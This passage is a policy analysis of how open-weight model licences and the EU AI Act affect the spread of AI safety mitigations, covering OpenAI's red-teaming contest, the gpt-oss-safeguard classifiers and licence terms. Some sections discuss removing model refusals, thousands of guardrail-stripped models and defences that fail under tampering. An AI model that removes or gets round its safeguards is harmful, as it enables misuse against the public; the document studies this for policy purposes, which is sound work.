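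Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* reports that teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter, and that judges from OpenAI and other leading laboratories would choose ten winners to receive $50,000 each. The contest attracted more than 600 teams and 5,900 participants, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a note from MCML, a German research centre. OpenAI paid less than $850 for each team that took part, far below the cost of hiring five skilled testers for three weeks, though many teams may never have submitted a finished report.

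A contest rewards only some useful findings. A team that confirmed a known flaw, or tested whether an old fix still worked, could not win a prize for novelty. The contest also did not pay anyone who found a flaw in the fourth week.

The timing also limited what OpenAI could do with the results. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) places the contest within a pattern of evaluating models alongside rapid product releases. By the time the entries arrived, people had already downloaded gpt-oss-20b, and OpenAI could not recall those copies. The findings could still help OpenAI train its next model and help deployers choose filters, but it is unclear how often they did either.

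OpenAI could have run the same contest under a more restrictive licence if it had given entrants permission to attack the model. But permission under Apache 2.0 doesn't expire, so a university can keep testing gpt-oss-20b years after the contest and publish what it finds without checking whether OpenAI still approves.

### A free classifier with its own community

Later in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety classifiers fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models. Most classifiers learn a fixed list of harms in training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that these instead read a policy the deployer writes and reason about whether a message breaks it.

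Suppose developer C wants its homework helper to explain the causes of a war but not to write a pupil's graded essay. No general list of harms is likely to include that rule. With gpt-oss-safeguard, C writes the rule in ordinary language and supplies it with each answer the classifier checks. If teachers complain that the rule is too strict, C can edit the text without retraining anything. Another school could also copy C's policy, since a page of text is easier to share and adapt than model weights.

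OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers under Apache 2.0, but its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* also mentions a usage policy. The model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, promotes the licence as free of copyleft restrictions and patent risk. A company could build the classifier into a commercial product and keep its improvements private.

OpenAI released the models with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that supports shared safety software. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST with $27 million so that smaller platforms would not have to build everything themselves. ROOST plans to provide policy templates and evaluation datasets as well as software.

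ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* announced a community for people who use such models. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, covers how to word a policy, how long to make it and how to connect the classifier to a moderation system. The guide gives deployers some of the practical knowledge that a licence doesn't provide. Community members can share what they learn, but Apache 2.0 doesn't require them to, and it is unclear how much they have contributed.

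The larger version of the classifier scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal multi-policy test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. But Maginative reports that, by OpenAI's own account, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. A platform with plenty of labelled data may therefore prefer to train its own classifier, and might keep both the data and the classifier to itself.

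The available download figures don't show whether permissively licensed classifiers spread further than restricted ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had nearly 155,000 downloads in a month despite its naming requirements and EU exclusion, so restrictive terms don't prevent wide use. But a search found no download counts for gpt-oss-safeguard or other permissively licensed classifiers. Even with those counts, a simple comparison would be misleading, because Llama Guard 4 is smaller than either version of gpt-oss-safeguard and belongs to a better-known series. If Meta moved Llama Guard 4 to Apache 2.0, researchers could run a fairer test by comparing its downloads before and after the change.

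### Removed guardrails spread as well

The freedom that let Microsoft strengthen DeepSeek-R1 also lets other people remove a model's refusals and publish the result. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one guardrail-removal technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Some people use such models for legitimate work, including security research, but others have used them to seek help with violence or fraud.

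The tenfold rise doesn't mean ten times as many people use models without guardrails. A single altered model may appear several times in different sizes and file formats, and Hugging Face itself has grown. Jewitt and colleagues counted 1.9 million models there in their February audit, so 6,000 would be about 0.3% of the total. But the figure covers only one technique and one website, and it doesn't reflect how widely each model is used.

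Removals have advantages over mitigations. Someone who wants a model without refusals looks for one and benefits from it directly, whereas a safer model benefits C's pupils but C has to find it, test it and pay to run it. A removal also works for its user even if everyone else keeps the original, while a mitigation protects the public only as far as deployers adopt it.

It is less clear that permissive licences caused the increase, since anonymous users can easily ignore a ban on removing guardrails. The NPR figures don't separate models whose licences allow guardrail removal from those whose licences forbid it. If Llama 3.2, which has such a ban, had as many altered versions per download as similar models under Apache 2.0, that would suggest the licence has almost no effect.

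### The 2026 move to simpler terms

Google and Meta have moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and NVIDIA to OpenMDW 1.1, which is also permissive. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 28 May that NVIDIA would use OpenMDW 1.1 for future releases of its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron model families.

OpenMDW is only a few paragraphs long. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) gives the full text as part of the Linux Foundation's request for recognition by the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences. Three of the licence's terms are directly relevant to safety work.

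OpenMDW explicitly places no restrictions or obligations on using, changing or sharing what a model produces. MIT and Apache 2.0 don't mention outputs. If B uses an OpenMDW model to write 5,000 refusals, C can train any model on them without wondering whether the model's developer might object. B would have needed written approval to do this with a model under NVIDIA's Community Model License.

Because OpenMDW also covers data and documentation, C could copy any refusal examples and test results that B published with its weights. Other people may still hold rights in the data, and the licence makes recipients responsible for clearing those rights.

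Finally, OpenMDW drops Apache 2.0's requirement to state that files have been changed. This saves work, but it also means that someone who weakens a model's refusals and passes it on would not have to say they changed it. This probably matters little, since Apache 2.0 doesn't require people to explain what they changed, and most redistributors omit even the licence text.

OpenMDW is still much less common than Apache 2.0 or MIT. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), published on the licence's website under the name cross, counted 48 groups of model releases from 12 publishers by the end of August. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of them. The count comes from the licence's promoters, but it is fairly strict. It leaves out third-party copies and compressed versions, and checks that the licence applies to the weights. In one case, a model's Hugging Face label had named a different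 licence from the one in its files.

Richard Fontana of Red Hat told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to choose the new OpenMDW licence over Apache 2.0 and knew of no plans to use it at Red Hat. He argues that unfamiliar terms create legal risk, and OpenMDW is unfamiliar to many lawyers. Approval by the Open Source Initiative would help, but it had not yet decided on the request when Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review* came out in August.

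### Revenue gates on the largest models

Some Chinese developers have instead moved to more restrictive licences, but mainly for their largest models. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence based on MIT. The main addition, quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, applies to companies that rent out models and whose annual revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $20 million. They must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative commercially.

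Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares several companies' approaches. The table combines its findings with the licences already described.

| Model | Licence | What a large hosting company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | No further permission |
| Meta Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | No further permission |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra | OpenMDW 1.1 | No further permission |
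| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | No further permission |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | No further permission |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | An agreement above a revenue threshold |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | An agreement above $20 million |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | An agreement above $20 million |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | MIT with an added condition | A security review above $10 billion |

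MiniMax's restriction on commercial use is looser than the complete ban it placed on its earlier M2.7 model. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro but raised the peak price of its hosted service by 350%. Developers can therefore seek income without restricting what others do with the weights.

The gates are meant to raise money, but they could also slow the spread of mitigations. Suppose B fine-tunes Kimi K3 to refuse more reliably. C may use B's version in its homework helper without Moonshot's agreement, because the licence exempts products that build the model into particular features. But K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so C almost certainly has to rent the model from a hosting company. If that company exceeds the threshold, it needs that agreement before it can offer B's version.

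Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the threshold "comically low" and expect almost every cloud platform that resells models to exceed it. But Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, which it describes as China's largest independent supplier of this kind, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, which is below the threshold. Hosts this small could offer B's version immediately, while larger ones would first need a deal that covers derivatives.

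A required contract also creates a political risk. Graham and Xu point out that the US government has been debating ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models. K3's licence requires most hosts to sign a contract with the developer, while the MIT licence requires none. A ban on such contracts could therefore stop American hosts that need one from offering K3 or any safer version of it.

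Researchers lose much less. Graham and Xu expect internal use and research to remain free, so a university with enough computing power can test K3 and publish the results. Mitigations for smaller models such as Qwen3.8-27B are also unaffected. The gates mostly affect mitigations for the largest models, which few people can run themselves and which could do the most harm if misused.

The original developers could in principle use the money for better safety work. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has talked with companies including Microsoft and DigitalOcean about taking up to 30% of revenue, but that the deals have not yet produced significant confirmed income. The reported terms do not commit Moonshot to spending any of the money on safety.

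### Cost, missing documentation and weak incentives

A model with a free licence can still be expensive to run. MAI-DS-R1 has 671 billion weights, and the main version stores each in two bytes, or about 1.3 terabytes in total. It would take 17 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and even Microsoft's FP8 version would need nine, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one. These hardware requirements probably explain the low download figures better than any legal concern does.

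Developers who want to copy a safety method rather than a model often can't find out what the method was. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten of the most widely downloaded model families from 2025, looking for safeguards specific to open weights. The developers of six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of deliberate tampering, and no developer described training a model to resist tampering.

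DeepSeek-R1's documentation mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for. Its MIT licence lets others copy anything DeepSeek published, but the documentation gave them no safeguards of these kinds to copy. Casper and colleagues caution that a company may use a safeguard without reporting it. If DeepSeek did so, the permissive licence did not spread that knowledge beyond the company.

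Published claims can also be unreliable. Casper and colleagues note that researchers often describe defences as withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attacked such defences, even the best withstood only several hundred steps of training. C therefore has reason to wait for an independent test, which someone has to pay for, before adopting B's safeguard.

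Casper and colleagues argue that private developers currently have limited incentives to build strong safeguards for open weights. The research is expensive, and a determined user can eventually remove the safeguards. Even so, Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released safety classifiers alongside their models. Publishing a classifier can improve a company's reputation, and it costs little once the company has built one for its own use. A small firm that improves that classifier for a single product gets less publicity from sharing the improvement and has to spend time documenting it.

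Deployers also face a running cost. Maginative reports that OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning in some recent launches. If C spent $10,000 a month on computing, the same share would be $1,600, for protection that its customers might never notice. A classifier that needed half the computing could matter more to C than one with a simpler licence.

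## How does the law change which terms developers choose?

The EU's AI Act gives developers a modest reason to choose open terms. The Act puts duties on companies, wherever they are based, that develop a general-purpose AI model and offer it in the EU under their own name. It waives some of those duties if the model has a free and open-source licence.

Under the European Commission's interpretation of these rules, set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much computing its training took. By the same reasoning, a safety classifier that can only label text as safe or unsafe probably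 falls outside these duties under any licence.

### What the exemption removes

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties under the Act. Under the guidelines, companies based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative there.

| Duty | Who gets the information | With an open licence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results | Regulators, on request | Waived |
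| Document the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies building the model into products | Waived |
| Appoint an EU representative | Not applicable | Waived |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Not applicable | Still required |
| Summarise the training content | The public | Still required |

The Act treats a model with published weights and documentation as already fairly transparent, so it requires less paperwork. The copyright and training-content duties still apply because an open licence reveals little about a model's training data.

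Other developers probably lose little safety knowledge because of the waiver. Regulators must keep the test results they receive confidential, so developers B and C would not have seen them anyway. C would lose the documentation meant for companies that build products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists intended tasks, use policies, technical requirements and training data as its contents. A known way to get past the model's refusals is arguably a "limitation", but the FAQ's list doesn't mention attacks or failed tests.

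To qualify for the exemption, a developer must also publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, which the Commission interprets to include its capabilities and limitations. Anyone can read this information, including B, whereas a developer without the exemption could choose to share its documentation only with companies planning to use the model in a product.

### Why the most advanced models don't benefit

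The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as risk that comes from the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

Openness can reasonably replace some paperwork, but publishing weights doesn't show that anyone has checked whether the model can help build a weapon. Whatever the licence, providers of these models must therefore test them, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

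A developer can't avoid these duties by adding safeguards. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk group, although they do count towards the duty to reduce risk. This makes particular sense for open-weight models, because other people can remove the safeguards.

The method for counting computing power is slightly more favourable to safety work. Developers need not count computing spent on evaluations or red-teaming, so extra testing can't push a model over the threshold. They must count computing used to generate training examples, unless the examples are publicly accessible. This gives developers only a tiny incentive to publish their refusal examples, because generating 5,000 refusals of 400 tokens (short pieces of text) each with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one 25-millionth of the threshold.

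### Which licence terms keep the exemption?

A licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model to count as free and open-source. The next table applies the European Commission's criteria to terms from licences already described. The examples are not Commission rulings.

| Term | Does the model keep the exemption? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep notices | Yes | MIT |
| Share derivatives on the same terms | Yes | GPL |
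| Non-commercial or research use only | No | CC BY-NC |
| Extra permission above a number of users | No | Llama 4 |
| Separate agreement for some commercial uses | No | Kimi K3 |
| No use for specified dangerous purposes | Possibly | OpenRAIL-M |

Safety restrictions in a licence may limit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but they must be proportionate and must not unfairly single out certain users. A ban on using a model to write malware would probably meet these conditions, though a long list that also forbids merely embarrassing uses might not.

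Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 would be a harder case. It requires a security review only of some very large companies, and the Commission could decide that this unfairly singles out one category of user. If GLM-5.3 has systemic risk, it would not qualify for the exemption under any licence.

The exemption for general-purpose models depends on the conditions for downloading a model as well as on its licence. The Commission treats requiring personal data much like requiring payment, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain. A company that asks for a name and date of birth before each download, as Meta does for Llama Guard 4, would have to show that it meets both requirements to claim the exemption for a general-purpose model.

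Developers may still charge for optional support or premium features. They lose the exemption if the model is free for academics but not for companies, or if it is available only through their own paid or advertising-funded website.

These rules favour both permissive and share-alike licences over the company-written agreements that Meta and Google used to prefer. They treat MIT and the GPL the same, so they do little to encourage share-alike terms. The incentive to choose either kind of licence is small for a large company, which can afford the paperwork and may need to document its models for customers anyway. It is stronger for a small developer outside the EU, which would otherwise have to pay for a representative.

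Google's and Meta's moves to Apache 2.0 in 2026 are consistent with this incentive. But both companies had other reasons to choose a licence that developers already understood, so the moves don't show that the incentive influenced them.

### Three invented licences

The Commission's criteria also apply to terms that would affect safety work more directly. Suppose A is choosing between three licences for a model without systemic risk and has published the necessary documentation.

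**Plain MIT** passes easily because B may change the model for any purpose and need only keep the copyright notice and licence text when distributing it.

**MIT with a duty to publish safety fixes** probably passes if the duty begins when B distributes its safer model. The Commission accepts licences that require people to make "modifications or improvements" available on the same or comparable terms, and this clause would be a narrow form of share-alike. The licence is less certain to pass if B must also publish a version it uses only internally, because the Commission wants people to be free to use and alter the model, and its example of an acceptable sharing duty begins at distribution.

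A version that also required B to hand over its refusal examples or test results would be even more doubtful, because these are not modifications of the model. A could still ask for more sharing than major AI licences do today and probably keep the exemption. If only A received the fixes, the clause would be harder to defend as share-alike, and an exclusive grant-back could also raise the competition problems described earlier.

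An MIT licence with an added ban on removing guardrails would probably not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The European Commission interprets the right to modify a model as the right to alter it freely, without payment "or other restrictions", and removing refusal training is an alteration. The Commission does allow safety terms, but these can only restrict using a model in dangerous areas, not changing it.

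A would have a better chance with a clause that let anyone weaken the safeguards but forbade using the weakened model to attack, say, computer networks. A university could then test the model without breaching the licence. A ban on distributing weakened copies would be riskier for A, because the Commission also expects people to be free to pass on modified versions.

NVIDIA softened and then dropped its guardrail clause in the months after the Commission published these guidelines, but there is no evidence that the guidelines caused the changes.

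### How the G7 would label the same licences

The G7 digital ministers approved a non-binding text on AI openness on 29 May 2026 that encourages governments and developers to use the same labels. The Open Source Initiative says it partnered with them for three months beforehand.

A model under the plain MIT licence would be "Open Weights AI" if its developer also released the code needed to run it. The version with a guardrail ban would probably be "Weights Available AI", because the G7 defines an open-source licence as one that permits modification without restrictions. The version with a duty to publish fixes is harder to classify, because the ministers point to established lists of open-source licences, which include share-alike licences but would not include a newly written clause.

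The G7 and the Commission disagree about safety restrictions in licences. A model whose licence forbids only its use in making weapons might keep the EU exemption, but the G7 would still label it "Weights Available". A developer who wanted the more open label would have to drop the ban. This probably matters more for marketing than for safety, because bans in licences are hard to enforce.

The G7's two most open categories would do more to spread mitigations. "Open Source AI" includes the code for training and testing a model, and the training data or a detailed description of any data the developer cannot share. With these, C could come much closer to repeating B's refusal training. But TechTarget reports that none of the 40 non-closed models in Stephen O'Grady's survey qualified for either category. "Open Weights" requires neither training code nor data, so a developer can earn that label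 while keeping its safety methods private.

### When does a company that fine-tunes a model become a provider?

The European Commission treats B as a provider only if B's changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original model. If every fine-tune made its developer a provider, B might have to write documentation and appoint a representative before publishing a safer model.

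B is unlikely to come close. Training computing is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Suppose A trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens:

- A used 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for B is 3 × 10²³.
- B fine-tunes the model on 460,000 examples, about as many as Microsoft used for MAI-DS-R1. At 2,000 tokens each, this takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

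B used less than 1/5,000 of the threshold amount of computing. If B couldn't find out or estimate how much computing A had used, the threshold would fall to a third of 10²³ FLOP, and B would still have used only about 1/600 of it. For a model with systemic risk, this fallback threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who puts a separate filter in front of A's model doesn't modify the model.

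The same threshold usually exempts people who remove safeguards, since removal tends to take little computing. A weakened model might pose a significantly different systemic risk, so the European Commission could argue that the person who weakened it had become a provider even below the threshold. But the Commission's FAQ treats the one-third figure as the deciding test and says that most fine-tuning creates no provider duties. The rule therefore protects people who add mitigations but does little to stop people from removing them.

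A company that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. These duties could discourage someone from retraining such a model on a huge scale to make it safer. The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects that more may do so as developers use more computing power.

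### What the Code of Practice adds

Model providers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act.

Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test these models. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exceptions. A signatory can skip this step if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

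The signatories promise to give evaluators the model versions with the fewest mitigations. This is useful even when the weights are public, because the company may hold a version that it never trained to refuse. An evaluator who gets this version doesn't have to remove the refusals from the public one, which could damage the model's other abilities.

But the chapter binds only companies that sign it, so any access or legal protection it gives evaluators doesn't extend to those who test most smaller open-weight models. These evaluators still depend on the licence and on voluntary safe harbours. Developers of smaller models may choose to follow the same commitments, but the Act doesn't require them to.

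The Code helps C less. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the draft's transparency section left out models that qualified for the open-source exemption. This matched the Act, which already waived the documentation that A would otherwise owe to companies like C. So if A's model is exempt, C must rely mainly on what A publishes for everyone.

If the model isn't exempt, the law gives C a way to get information that the licences described earlier don't offer. If A fails to provide the required documentation, a company that builds products on the model can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. B has no equivalent right to A's safety methods just because it wants to improve them.

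### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, require mitigations and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market, though a recall would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

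The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some of the requests asked about safety, including independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content. An open licence would not have excused these companies, because the exemption doesn't cover the summary.

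Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. If C used it to report a flaw in A's model, the AI Office could investigate, but other deployers would learn about the flaw only if the AI Office or A told them.

The July 2025 guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. A search found no replacement for the guidelines. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the official text of Article 53 shows no changes to the open-source exemption. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a newer set of answers from the AI Office that covers open-source and modified models. The AI Office expects to keep resolving most problems through technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail.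 A developer with an unusual safety clause in its licence could therefore ask the AI Office about it before release, though an informal answer would not bind a court.
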